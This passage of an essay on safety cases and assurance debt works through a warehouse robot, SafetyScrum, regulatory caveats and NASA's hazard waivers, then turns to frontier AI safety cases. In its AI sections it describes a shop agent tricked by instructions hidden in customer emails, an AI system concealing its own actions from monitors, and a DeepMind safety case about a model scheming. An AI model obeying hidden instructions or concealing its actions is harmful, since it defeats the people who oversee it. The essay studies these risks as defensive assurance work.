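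The larger example comes from Raytheon Canada's air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software may show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that codes stay unique except for a tolerably short time. An aircraft arriving from elsewhere may already have a code that is in use, so the software has to detect duplicates quickly, and part of the evidence that it does so comes from simulations. But nobody has yet analysed whether the simulations cover all the hazardous scenarios, so confidence in their coverage is low. That lowers confidence in the claims that depend on them, and the original doubt about arriving aircraft can no longer count as resolved with high confidence. An engineer can trace the problem to the missing analysis and put that analysis in next month's plan.

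Bloomfield and colleagues treat open doubts more strictly. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases, any uninvestigated doubt makes the claim it concerns "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. The team can close the case only by refuting the doubt, changing the system or the argument, or accepting the doubt as a residual risk and justifying that decision. If the investigation shows that a lower claim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported rather than false. For example, if the wet-floor trials show that the robot cannot stop in the dock from full speed, a speed limit might still make it safe there, but the team has to make that argument.

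They also prefer a case that argues positively for safety, and they use defeaters to probe it. Even so, one of their examples shows how much a single doubt can improve a claim. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. The doubt is that any of these might work today but fail next week. The original claim didn't cover the future, so the electrician has to rewrite it.

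### Five doubts about whether the robot stops

The robot's second claim is that when it detects someone 4 metres away, it stops before touching them. At the concept stage nobody can test this, but the team can work out what would make it false. It plans a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and brakes that take 0.2 seconds to engage, and it assumes that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the brakes slow the robot at *a* metres per second squared, the two of them together cover

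0.62 + 3.525/*a* metres

before the robot stops. The first term is the distance they cover before the brakes engage, and the second is the distance they cover during braking. The total stays below 4 metres only if *a* is at least about 1.05. The team adds some margin and writes a requirement that the robot must slow at 1.25 metres per second squared or more, fully loaded, on every floor in the warehouse. That leaves just over half a metre to spare, and the engineer choosing the wheels and brakes now has a number to work to.

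The team then lists reasons the claim could still be false. The figures in the table are invented. All except those for the wet floor assume the 1.5 metres per second squared that the team hopes for on dry concrete.

| The robot stops in time, unless... | Why this matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| the floor is wet | Nobody knows whether the wheels grip well enough to meet the requirement | Planned test: braking trials on wet concrete, using sample wheels on a loaded trolley |
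| the power fails | The planned brakes need electricity to work | Design change: brakes that springs close when the power goes off |
| somebody overloads it | With 350 kilograms on a 100-kilogram robot, the same braking force gives a stopping gap of about 4.1 metres | Design change: a weight sensor that keeps the robot from moving with more than 200 kilograms |
| the person steps out from behind a rack | The person may be much closer than 4 metres when the scanner first detects them | Requirement: no more than 0.5 metres per second near the ends of racks, where the robot then needs only about 1 metre |
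| the person is running | At 3 metres per second, the two cover about 4.7 metres before the robot stops | Requirement: a ban on running in the robot's aisles, with regular checks |

The first response affects the order of the work. The company should run the wet-floor trials before it buys wheels, because the results could change which wheels it chooses. A loaded trolley is enough for a first answer, but the full trials on the finished prototype still have to follow. Until there are results, the team marks this evidence unavailable.

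The power failure and the overloading are cheap to deal with now. Spring-closed brakes may cost little more than the other kind if the company has not yet bought either, but it would have to redesign the axle to fit them later.

The doubt about the rack shows that the claim is too narrow, because it covers only people whom the scanner detects at 4 metres. A team could run hundreds of perfect braking trials at that distance and never notice the gap. The speed limit resolves the doubt only if the scanner can detect a person at least a metre away despite the racks, so the team has to add a claim about the warehouse layout.

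The team could also address the doubt about running by cutting the top speed to 1.25 metres per second. The robot would then stop within about 3.9 metres even with somebody running towards it. At the concept stage this means changing one line in the specification, but a year later it could mean telling customers that deliveries will be slower than promised. If the company decides that it needs the higher speed and bans running instead, it must accept some doubt about whether people will obey, and it will get most of the evidence only after the robots are at work.

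A full safety case is much larger than a table of five doubts about one claim. Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe a safety case in this notation for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The case has 509 nodes, and they call it medium-sized.

### Confirmation bias

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they begin with the conclusion. A team writes "the robot is acceptably safe" and then looks for evidence to support it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of Leveson's criticisms, including the premise that teams produce safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Starting early relieves the pressure to defend a system that the company has already paid for, but it does not remove this risk, because it also gives the team more time to grow attached to its claims and to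 design tests that will support them.

Hawkins replies that a team can state a claim without assuming it is true. The team then tries to find out whether it is true, as a scientist does with a hypothesis, and looks for challenges at each level to guard against bias. Diemert and colleagues agree that an argument which tries to prove safety directly is open to confirmation bias, and they cite the Nimrod as an example. They think traditional notations put little emphasis on doubt, which makes people less likely to question what the diagram shows. In eliminative argumentation, by contrast, engineers can write very little without recording doubts.

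The reply is strongest when it changes which tests a team runs. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The statistician I. J. Good's measure is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so even impressive-looking evidence scores zero if it is equally likely either way.

Suppose the claim is that the robot stops in time everywhere in the warehouse, including the dock. If the claim is true, the robot has a 99% chance of passing a set of trials on dry concrete. If it is false, the trouble is probably on the wet floor, so the robot still has a 90% chance of passing the dry trials. The ratio of these chances is only 1.1, so a pass should raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 52%. For trials on the wet floor, the chances of passing might be 95% if the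 claim is true and 5% if it is false. That ratio is 19, so a pass should raise confidence from 50% to 95%. A team that wanted reassurance could run dry trials for a month, but it would find it hard to justify leaving out the wet ones if it had already written down "unless the floor is wet" as an exception to the claim.

The search for defeaters still leaves much to the team's judgement. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the lower claims fully support the top one with the question of whether the team has found every doubt. They respond with a further argument that experienced people searched systematically, and admit that some doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues leave search methods to a separate document. The people searching have usually designed the system themselves, and they are unlikely to list doubts about a belief that the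 whole team shares.

Outside sources of doubt help with this. Hawkins relies on independent reviewers, who can bring in contrary evidence from other systems and notice unstated assumptions. Hobbs (2024), in *The Safety Case as a Process Driver*, describes a Canadian flight school that used its incident reports as defeaters, so that doubts came from events as well as from its staff's imagination. But a robot at the concept stage has no incident reports because nobody is using it yet, although similar robots may have some.

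Bias can also return when the team decides what to do about a doubt. Hawkins tells developers to concentrate on significant challenges. This is sensible, because trivial ones would otherwise overwhelm them, but somebody who already believes that the robot is safe will find fewer challenges significant. The notation of Diemert and colleagues lets an author mark a doubt as residual without arguing further. Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification, but the same people may write it. The Nimrod's duct fire was on the list of hazards, but the project team rated it "Tolerable".

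Engineers have shown that eliminative argumentation is workable by using it on real products, including BlackBerry's software, as BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes. To show that it reduces bias, researchers would need to compare teams that list defeaters with similar teams that do not, and count the serious faults each group misses. Hawkins illustrates the 2025 method on one simplified pump and leaves validation by independent developers on more complex systems to later work.

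A team also has to know roughly what a system will do before listing how the system might fail. The warehouse company could write down five doubts about stopping because it understood what stopping involves. The developer of an AI model may not know before training which abilities the model will gain. The developer can still state early what the model must never do and how it will look for dangerous abilities, but it can't list many of the specific doubts until there is a model to examine.

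## The view that some assurance can be postponed if it is recorded

A team cannot gather all the evidence for a safety case before it can list the doubts about its system. Some engineers therefore let a project continue with known gaps in its safety case, provided the team records the gaps, limits the harm they could do in the meantime, and holds back the release until they are dealt with. These engineers still want hazard analysis to start early, but they do not expect complete evidence for every version of the design.

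### Why a project might wait

Projects usually consider more designs than they build. The UK Ministry of Defence advises project teams weighing several options to start one generic safety case and develop it for each option (*Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, ASEMS Online, 2024). When a team rejects an option, it can close that option's safety case and keep it for reference. The early analysis helps the team choose, but a month of trials on a rejected design would mostly be wasted. It therefore makes sense to study every option lightly and gather the expensive evidence only for the chosen one.

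A team also learns from trials what it needs to claim. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser cite a survey of 31 practitioners, most of them experienced in safety-critical work, in which half reported that a project's initial hazard analysis did not always find safety problems early. Their own drone project, Dronology, had the same difficulty. Emergency responders asked whether the drones could take off from a small boat. The software already had a command that sent a drone back to its launch coordinates, but the boat might have moved since launch, and the drone would then land in the river. Even if the boat had not moved, a small error in the satellite position could bring the drone down on somebody aboard. The hazard came from combining an existing feature with a new request, so the team could hardly have listed it beforehand.

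Some gaps have no known fix. After a drone fell 30 metres during a handover to a human operator, the Dronology team wanted drones to hover in place during handovers, but another of its safety requirements gives the operator immediate control. The team considered better training, preflight checklists, audible warnings and software interlocks, and found none of them perfect. If the team had stopped flying until it had a complete answer, it would have lost the flights that could show which of these measures worked.

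These reasons do not apply to every gap. The top claim includes the wet floor in the warehouse robot's loading dock, and the company knows which trials it needs, which take two days. Its only reason to postpone them would be that it is busy, which is much weaker than the other reasons.

### The ten activities of SafetyScrum

SafetyScrum is Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's method for postponing safety work without losing track of it. It adds safety tasks to Scrum, in which a software team works in short cycles called sprints. The team picks the work for each sprint from the backlog, a list of "stories" that each briefly state something the system must do.

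| Activity | What the team does | Example from Dronology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System stories | Writes down what the system must do | Several drones can fly a mission together |
| 2. First hazard analysis | Looks for what could go wrong and how serious it would be | An inaccurate satellite position hides the fact that two drones are too close |
| 3. Safety stories | Turns each non-trivial hazard into one or more requirements | Each drone's position must be accurate to within a metre |
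| 4. Safety design | Chooses a way to meet each requirement | In towns, the system locates each drone by at least two independent means |
| 5. Trace links | Connects hazards to safety stories, designs, code and tests | A link shows that group missions depend on accurate positions |
| 6. Sprint planning | Schedules safety stories close to the features that depend on them | The work on accurate positions belongs near the work on group missions |
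| 7. Sprint hazard analysis | Checks new features, and their effects on old ones, before each sprint | Launching from a boat conflicts with the return command |
| 8. Sprint work | Builds and tests, and records any new hazard that appears | The drone falls during a handover |
| 9. Safety case | Updates the claims and evidence | The team adds a claim about hovering after a handover |
| 10. Safety gateway | Decides at the end of the sprint whether the release is safe, and for what | Field tests continue, but routes may not overlap |

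The trace links make the debt visible. Suppose the team has finished the code for group missions, but the safety story about accurate positions is still open. The link between them shows that the release contains a feature without the protection it depends on. After each sprint, the team can list all such features.

A Scrum team normally has a Scrum Master, who guides the work, and a Product Owner, who represents the customer. SafetyScrum adds a Safety Master, who coordinates the hazard analyses, makes sure that the safety stories and trace links exist, presses for safety stories to be scheduled in good time, and has the final say on whether a product is safe to release. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser created the role so that teams would not neglect safety to meet delivery deadlines.

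The Safety Master can also approve a release for a limited purpose, such as Dronology's field tests under the temporary ban on overlapping routes. In an industry that requires certification, the team may need to spend whole sprints fixing safety problems or preparing evidence before a release.

### Dronology's three sprints

The Dronology team did a lot of safety work before postponing any. Six people spent about 80 person-hours on the project's first hazard analysis. The team chose to start with collision avoidance controlled from a central system, and deferred the sensors that would let each drone detect obstacles for itself. That choice made the satellite positions more important, because the central system had little else it could use to detect that two drones were about to collide.

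The team then used SafetyScrum for three sprints to prepare for a public demonstration of a river rescue in April 2018. Six people brainstormed for about two and a half hours and listed 66 potential hazards. They left most of the hardware problems, such as broken propellers, to preflight inspections and checklists. They left most of the miscellaneous hazards, such as geese and other people's drones, to checklists or outside bodies such as the police. From the remaining hazards they chose 12 to address in the three sprints, and wrote seven safety stories and 34 design rules. Under one rule, each drone had to climb to its own altitude, at least 4 metres from any other drone's, before flying to its route.

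The plan gave 42 units of effort to development and 48 to testing. The team put optional work in the third sprint to leave room for hazards it had not yet found. During the first sprint, team members visited the river and saw that the take-off area was narrow. A drone with a small position error could land near the edge and topple into the water. The team added a visual check before the final landing command, scheduled it early in the second sprint, and dropped some of the work planned for the third.

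The team also postponed landing drones on a boat. Drones could take off from the boat, but the return command sent them to a safe spot on the riverbank. This postponement was sound because avoiding boat landings removed the risk as well as the assurance work. Relying on operator training after the handover accident was less secure, because a trained operator can still leave the throttle in the wrong position.

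SafetyScrum worked in the sense that the team found a new hazard and had room in its schedule to deal with it. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser call the paper a case study and do not claim that the method will suit other projects. They developed it on the same project, whose risks they considered lower than those of self-driving cars or medical devices. They give no figures for the safety debt open at each gateway and do not say what became of every hazard outside the 12.

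The safety case can lag behind the code even when development cycles are short. SINTEF's *SafeScrum* describes a related method, whose developers in Norway found that some manufacturers issued the safety case as much as six months after writing the last code. In response, they published a book in 2018 on building the safety case during development, and concluded that teams should do this from the first day.

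### Caveats on a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence has a more formal way to carry a gap. A project may have to pass a milestone with incomplete information on some safety issues, and in ASEMS Online the ministry allows this with "caveats" on the safety case. A caveat limits how people may use the equipment until the information arrives. The official with delegated responsibility for safety has to consider four questions:

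- How will the people who need to know about the limit find out?
- How will the project enforce it?
- Does it create new hazards or make known ones worse?
- Could several limits interact in a way that makes the system less safe?

Suppose the robot company adds the caveat that robots may not enter the loading dock until it has finished the wet-floor trials. It tells the warehouse manager, but the night shift never hears about it. A painted line on the floor would inform everybody but wouldn't stop a robot, so the company also blocks the dock in the navigation software. The robots now leave their loads at the entrance, where forklift trucks turn, and staff have to walk there to collect them. Suppose another caveat bans running in the robots' aisles, and one of those aisles is the only way to the entrance. Each limit sounded harmless when the company considered it separately, but together they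 give a worker who is late for a lorry a reason to break the ban on running.

The ministry also warns against rushing the decision to remove a caveat to meet a milestone. Removing a caveat takes as much care as adding one, and the project has to plan for it, hold reviews and go through the normal approvals. For the robot, one afternoon of successful trials with a hose is not enough to unblock the dock. Someone has to check that the trials used the current wheels, a full load and a floor like the dock's, and the person who approved the caveat has to agree that the evidence is sufficient.

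If a project cannot yet reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, it records the risk in its hazard log as an uncompleted action and includes it in the safety plan for the next phase. The ministry treats assumptions similarly. An early safety case may rest on several assumptions because the trials have not happened yet, and the ministry wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to review those that evidence cannot replace. It suggests a separate list of assumptions, which the project can circulate well before anyone writes the full safety report.

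### Gaps that hold up approval

Some regulators let a project continue with known gaps but stop it before the gaps can do harm. The American company Westinghouse submitted its AP1000 nuclear reactor for a British design review in 2007. In December 2011 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2011) granted interim acceptance because Westinghouse's written plans led it to believe the company could resolve all 51 remaining issues. Nobody could start building a reactor to the design until Westinghouse had addressed them.

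Westinghouse then stopped work on the 51 issues until 2014. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse AP1000 completes GDA process in the UK*, it had been waiting for its majority owner, Toshiba, to buy a stake in NuGeneration, which planned to build three of the reactors in Cumbria. If no British customer had appeared, Westinghouse would have saved the cost of closing the issues. No AP1000 was operating or under construction in Britain, so the delay endangered nobody there.

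The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017) records about 600 new documents, 500 regulatory questions and 1,020 meetings for the remaining work. The regulator's staff spent almost 6,000 days on this phase, for which Westinghouse paid about £11.5 million, and the last issue closed in March 2017. These figures do not show what the same work would have cost in 2011, but the regulator observes that a significant pause can make it difficult to show that a design still meets current technical standards.

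Even then, the regulator left 708 smaller findings from the whole review for the future operator to resolve. It generally lets a finding wait if the answer depends on the site, the operator's choices, a partly built plant, or more detail than a design review can reasonably demand. These are good reasons to wait because the evidence does not yet exist, whereas the robot company could get its evidence about wet concrete this week.

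For an earlier reactor, the regulator had specified 17 points during construction by which the operator had to close particular findings. The operator's own schedule had only four such points, and the regulator concluded that the mismatch was unhelpful. It now lets the operator propose the dates as part of the construction schedule, which the regulator must still agree to.

Aircraft regulators face the same problem with known faults in electronics and software. The US regulator, the FAA, advises manufacturers in *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) on problems that are still open when they apply for approval. The manufacturer classifies each problem by its possible effect, notes any limits on use, and looks for links with other open problems. The manufacturer should fix a problem before approval if it could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, unless a mitigation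 or justification makes its effect acceptable.

The FAA also distinguishes between a "resolved" problem, which somebody has fixed and checked, and a "closed" one, for which a formal review has confirmed that the fix works. A manufacturer may count a safeguard that somebody else controls only after confirming it with them. If the robot is safe in the dock only because the warehouse manager keeps people out, the company has to ask the manager whether that happens.

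### Debt cards and the containment test

In *Position*, Wallich and Douglas apply this kind of record-keeping to AI. They argue that developers already defer safety problems continually and should track and manage the resulting debt. Each card in their debt register links a safety claim, its evidence and the organisation's decision about the gap between them. The register compiles these cards from the bottom up and is meant to complement existing governance.

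A containment test can help an organisation decide whether a gap can stay open. The harm must take longer to occur than detection and response combined. For example, if a failure does damage after ten hours, and the operator needs six hours to notice it and two to stop it, there are two hours to spare. If noticing takes nine hours, the response finishes an hour too late.

The robot's brake pads could pass this test. The robot needs a deceleration of at least about 1.05 metres per second squared to stop in time on dry concrete. Suppose that wear reduces the deceleration by at most 0.01 a day, and that the company changes the pads once a check shows it has fallen below 1.2. The company then has at least 15 days from when the deceleration drops below 1.2 to when braking becomes unsafe. A weekly check finds the drop within 7 days and changing the pads takes 1 day, so the robot has new pads within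 8 days.

The wet floor fails the test. A robot that cannot stop there may hit somebody within three seconds, and a supervisor might need two seconds to notice and one more to press the emergency button. Even then, the button would apply the same brakes on the same wet floor. Closer supervision cannot make up for this gap, so the company has to keep the robot out of the dock or make it travel slowly there.

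A system can also pass the test until somebody gives it a new task. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to draft replies to customers' emails, and nobody has tested whether a customer could hide instructions in an email that the chatbot would obey. The shop then turns the chatbot into an agent, which sends replies and pays refunds by itself. An invented card for the gap might change as follows:

| Entry | Chatbot that drafts replies | Agent that sends replies and pays refunds |
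|---|---|---|
| Claim the shop relies on | Staff catch harmful drafts before they go out | The agent ignores instructions hidden in emails |
| Evidence so far | Staff caught all 50 harmful drafts planted in a trial | None |
| Exposure | Somebody approves a bad draft | A thief receives money, or a stranger receives private details |
| Time until harm | None occurs before a member of staff approves the draft | Seconds |
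| Detection and response | Staff read each draft and delete bad ones | Staff review the log once a day and need an hour to stop the agent |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of engineering |
| Next review | Before the chatbot gets any new powers | Before launch |
| Decision | Carry the gap while staff read every draft | Block the launch |

The gap is the same in both columns, since nobody has tested the model with hidden instructions. The language model may not have changed, but the old evidence was about the staff, and the agent no longer needs their approval. If the shop had recorded only that the chatbot was "low risk", it might have carried that rating over to the agent.

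The shop could contain the refunds by holding each payment for 48 hours. Staff would find a bad payment within 24 hours and stop it within another hour, leaving 23 hours to spare. Delaying emails that contain private details would help less because customers expect prompt replies, so staff might keep approving those emails.

All these times hold only if somebody recognises the failure. A thief could make a false refund look exactly like an ordinary one, and staff might read the log every day without noticing it. An AI system that concealed its own actions would pose the same problem. In such cases nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the detection time, so the shop should not treat the gap as contained.

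### A calculation for the robot

If a gap can safely be left open for a while, the company can ask whether waiting would save work. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is developing a trailer for the robot. Braking trials with the trailer would take 10 days now, or 15 days if the company waits until the design is final, because it would have to rebuild the test rig. But customers may not want the trailer, in which case the company would drop it and not need the trials.

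With a 40% chance of dropping the trailer, the company has a 60% chance of spending the 15 days, so the expected time if it waits is 9 days, one day less than testing now. With a 20% chance of dropping it, the expected time rises to 12 days, and the company should test now. The two choices take the same expected time when the chance of dropping the trailer is one in three.

The company may also be able to postpone the test with less extra work later. Suppose that spending one day now on documenting and storing the rig would cut the later work from 15 days to 12. With a 40% chance of dropping the trailer, the expected total is 8.2 days, which is less than either testing now or simply waiting. With a 20% chance, it is 10.6 days, so testing now is still slightly better.

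This calculation leaves out what the trials might reveal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trailer's brakes are too weak, and that a redesign would take 5 days now or 60 after the company has ordered the parts. Testing now then takes an expected 10.5 days, while waiting takes 12.6, even with a 40% chance of dropping the trailer. Testing now becomes the better choice, although the time needed for the trials themselves hasn't changed. Waiting makes most sense if the team expects the test to confirm what it already believes, but such a team may be overconfident.

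Postponed work also tends to pile up. If the company has ten gaps like the trailer, each with a 40% chance of disappearing, it can expect six to remain. Those six would need 90 days of trials, compared with 100 if it had done everything early. But the early trials would have been spread over the project, whereas the postponed ones may all fall just before the release, when the pressure to skip some of them is greatest.

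### Why harm to outsiders does not fit in the sum

The company could count the risk of injury as a further loss from waiting. Suppose that pilot customers will use the trailer while the company waits, and that the untested brakes create a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious injury, which the early trials would remove. If the company treats an injury as equivalent to losing 800 days of work, the risk adds 0.8 days. The expected loss from waiting is then 9.8 days, still less than the 10 days for early trials, so by this calculation the company should leave the brakes untested.

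One problem is that the company saves time while a warehouse worker risks a broken leg. When the company risks losing 15 of its own days to save 10, it can offset losses with gains over many projects, but the worker cannot offset an injury with the time the company saved on another robot.

The company also chose the value of 800 days, and it benefits from choosing a low one. The 1-in-1,000 chance is a guess at what the trials would measure. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the risk would add 8 days instead of 0.8, but the company cannot find this out without doing the work it wants to postpone.

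Cost is still relevant to safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains that British law requires an operator to reduce risk until the time, trouble and money needed for any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This rule deliberately favours the person at risk. In the trailer example, with the same numbers as before, testing now takes one extra day and removes a risk that the company itself values at 0.8 days. One day is only a quarter more than 0.8 days, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so under this rule the company should run the trials first.

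A company can avoid much of the difficulty by first asking who would be in danger while the gap is open. If outsiders would be, it contains the danger or closes the gap. It then uses the calculation in days only to choose among the remaining options, such as testing the trailer now or keeping it in a fenced hall until customers decide.

### Conditions for leaving a gap open

These methods suggest five conditions for acceptable debt:

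1. **Limited use.** The company restricts the system to conditions that its existing evidence covers, or to places where a failure would hurt nobody. It enforces the restriction and checks that it does not create another hazard.
2. **Containment.** If people could still come to harm, somebody can detect the failure and stop it in time. The company has tried this out with the people who would have to respond.
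3. **An owner.** One named person is responsible for closing the gap and has the staff and money to do it.
4. **A review date.** The owner looks at the gap again on a fixed date, and sooner if the system, its use or its surroundings change.
5. **A blocked release.** The record names the step that the project may not take while the gap is open, and the person who can stop it has no stake in the deadline.

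The dock meets these conditions if the navigation software keeps the robots out, the test engineer has two days booked in the hall, and the safety manager will not unblock the dock without the results. A record that says only "wet-floor braking: to be confirmed" is accurate but does not meet them, because it does not oblige anybody to act.

Some assurance cannot be postponed because there is no satisfactory way to limit the risk in the meantime. If an AI developer cannot detect a dangerous behaviour and does not know how to prevent it, recording the problem on a card does not make it acceptable. The developer may have to keep the model away from the people and systems it could harm, or not build it.

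### Registers that people ignore

A serious objection is that organisations get used to their own lists of dangers. NASA kept such a list for the space shuttle. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 5,396 hazards on the list. NASA had placed 4,222 of these in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, which let the shuttle fly with parts that nobody could redesign or replace. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The list included the heat protection that failed on *Columbia*, and NASA already had a hazard report on debris strikes.

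Successful flights made the problem worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's original design did not allow for foam breaking off and hitting the orbiter. When foam did hit it and the shuttle still came home, engineers took the flight as evidence that the design could tolerate the strikes. They had made a similar mistake with the rubber seals that failed on *Challenger* in 1986. NASA first put the joint containing the seals in its most critical category, then downgraded it. In the month before the accident, NASA "closed out" the problem in its reporting system, which removed the debt from the record without making the joint safer.

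The comparison with assurance debt is imperfect because many of the waivers covered parts that NASA had no practical way to replace, so they were closer to permanently accepted risks than to work that somebody planned to finish. The shuttle might also have been more dangerous without any list. But the case shows that people may stop worrying about a danger even when it is recorded in the most critical category.

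One remedy is to shorten the list of waivers. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA removed out-of-date waivers, and in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, predicted that the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on the real problems. This is reasonable if engineers remove an entry because the danger has gone, but not if they remove it because the list is too long, as happened with the joint on *Challenger*.

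The Board recommended giving an independent technical authority the sole power to waive technical standards. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. SafetyScrum's Safety Master has similar power over releases but belongs to the project team, and may find it hard to refuse colleagues who have worked towards the same deadline for months.

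A company can also make it inconvenient to neglect a gap. Permission to use the robot with an open gap could expire on the review date unless somebody outside the project renews it. If everyone forgot about the worn brake pads, the robots would stop working, and the warehouse manager would soon call about it.

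## The view that the argument should wait for the release decision

Writing claims early and keeping a register of gaps depend on a team knowing roughly what its safety case will have to cover. A company training a general-purpose AI model knows much less about this than the warehouse company does. It can reasonably argue that writing the full safety case should wait until it has a finished model and must decide whether to release it. Until then, it would run tests and keep the results, but not write the argument.

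### Why a developer might wait

A developer chooses a model's data, size and training method, but learns what the model can do by testing it. The claim that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon may be true halfway through training and false a month later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will make it safe. A developer who wrote the argument before training would have to guess at both.

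Safety staff are also scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a full draft of the safety case takes 20 working days, and that the model changes enough to need a new draft four times, the last just before release. Writing all four drafts takes 80 days, and the first three are obsolete by the end. A team that writes only the last one has 60 more days for testing, which may reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

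### Hazards without a setting

The third reason for waiting is that a general-purpose model has no fixed setting from which to work out hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the safety engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. The engineers describe the environment, including the weather, sensors and trained crew. They state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They specify how the system will work only after this check, then verify that it meets the requirements and complete the assurance case.

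The first five steps are difficult for a foundation model, a general model that other companies build into many different products. A misplaced decimal point is harmless in a short story but could kill somebody in a drug dose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that new tools or instructions can also change what a system can do after it is deployed, so evidence from one configuration may not settle questions about another.

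The developer also has to decide which harms count. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of a model with a wrongly specified goal, a well-established hazard. They ask whether this hazard becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or when somebody can foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask who decides.

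When the setting is unknown, one option is to assume the worst: hostile users, dangerous applications and catastrophic results. Bloomfield and Rushby find this plausible, but complain that the international commitments that take this approach do not explain how the particular cases were chosen. Another option is to leave the first five steps to the companies that build products with the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their software. It concludes that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which AI developers do not currently provide. The robot company may therefore need evidence that only the model's developer can produce.

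*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) gives a more drastic answer. It calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, specialised systems for many safety-critical uses. A company that followed this advice could go back to deriving hazards in the usual way.

The lack of a fixed setting is a weaker reason for waiting than it seems, because a model that anybody can use for anything still has no fixed setting when it goes on sale. To get one, the developer would have to wait until each customer had chosen a use, or restrict the release to a few uses, and it could already choose those restrictions before training.

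### The safety cases proposed in 2024

Two papers from 2024 shaped how AI developers think about safety cases, and both tied them to deployment. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys them in a specific setting. The probability of catastrophe must stay below a threshold, such as 0.1%, for a limited "deployment window", and extending the window requires a new assessment. The developer starts from the proposed deployment and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, then assesses each part of the system and the ways the parts might combine to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues count use inside the developer's own company as deployment. They mention earlier stages only to say that a developer could adapt the framework to decisions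 about whether to continue training.

They describe four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The system could not cause one while particular restrictions and monitoring are in place |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one, but reliably behaves as its developer intends |
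| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe |

An inability argument suits a developer that wants to wait. Testers work out plans by which a user or the model itself might cause a catastrophe, and design simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to master. The developer then trains the model to do these tasks. If the model still fails, it probably could not carry out the plans either. The developer needs a trained model for this but does not need to know every setting, because the claim covers all realistic ones.

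Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also use deployment as their main example in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, and mention that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run. But they advise building the case gradually during development, so that safety is part of the design "rather than tagged on at the end". They recommend that developers sketch the intended argument, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, look for gaps, and keep records that may later serve as evidence.

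Sketching the argument before writing it in full largely answers the point about scarce staff. If a sketch takes 2 days, the team in the earlier example could sketch the argument three times and write it in full once in 26 days. That is only 6 days more than waiting, and the sketches might improve the tests. Barrett and colleagues found that examining the argument for their fictional robot company led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. Their trial was a role-playing exercise, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a real company.

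Researchers soon built on the 2024 papers. Feakins and colleagues list templates and sketches from the UK AI Security Institute and others, including an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and another based on controlling a model that might misbehave. Google DeepMind produced a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how an outside team checked the case's logic, weighed its evidence and searched for counterclaims. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a few developers had begun to use safety cases, and only for partial or specific risks.

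The case for waiting also gets weaker as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then control and later trustworthiness, and Buhl and colleagues likewise thought inability arguments would not last. A developer can test for inability after training, but a control argument depends on monitoring software, access restrictions and people who can respond to an alarm, all of which somebody has to put in place beforehand.

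### Greenblatt's case for evidence over argument

Ryan Greenblatt makes a different criticism in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He thinks that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers in practice" by putting them in the position of "trying to argue why a model is safe". He expects the effects to be worse because a company that could not make a good safety case very likely would not stop, and would want the document to make the company look good. Since experts disagree so much about the risks, he writes, "collecting relevant evidence/information seems more helpful than focusing on safety cases or compliance".

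Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A report would set out the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents and staff interviews, along with any risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report and check what the company had removed before publication.

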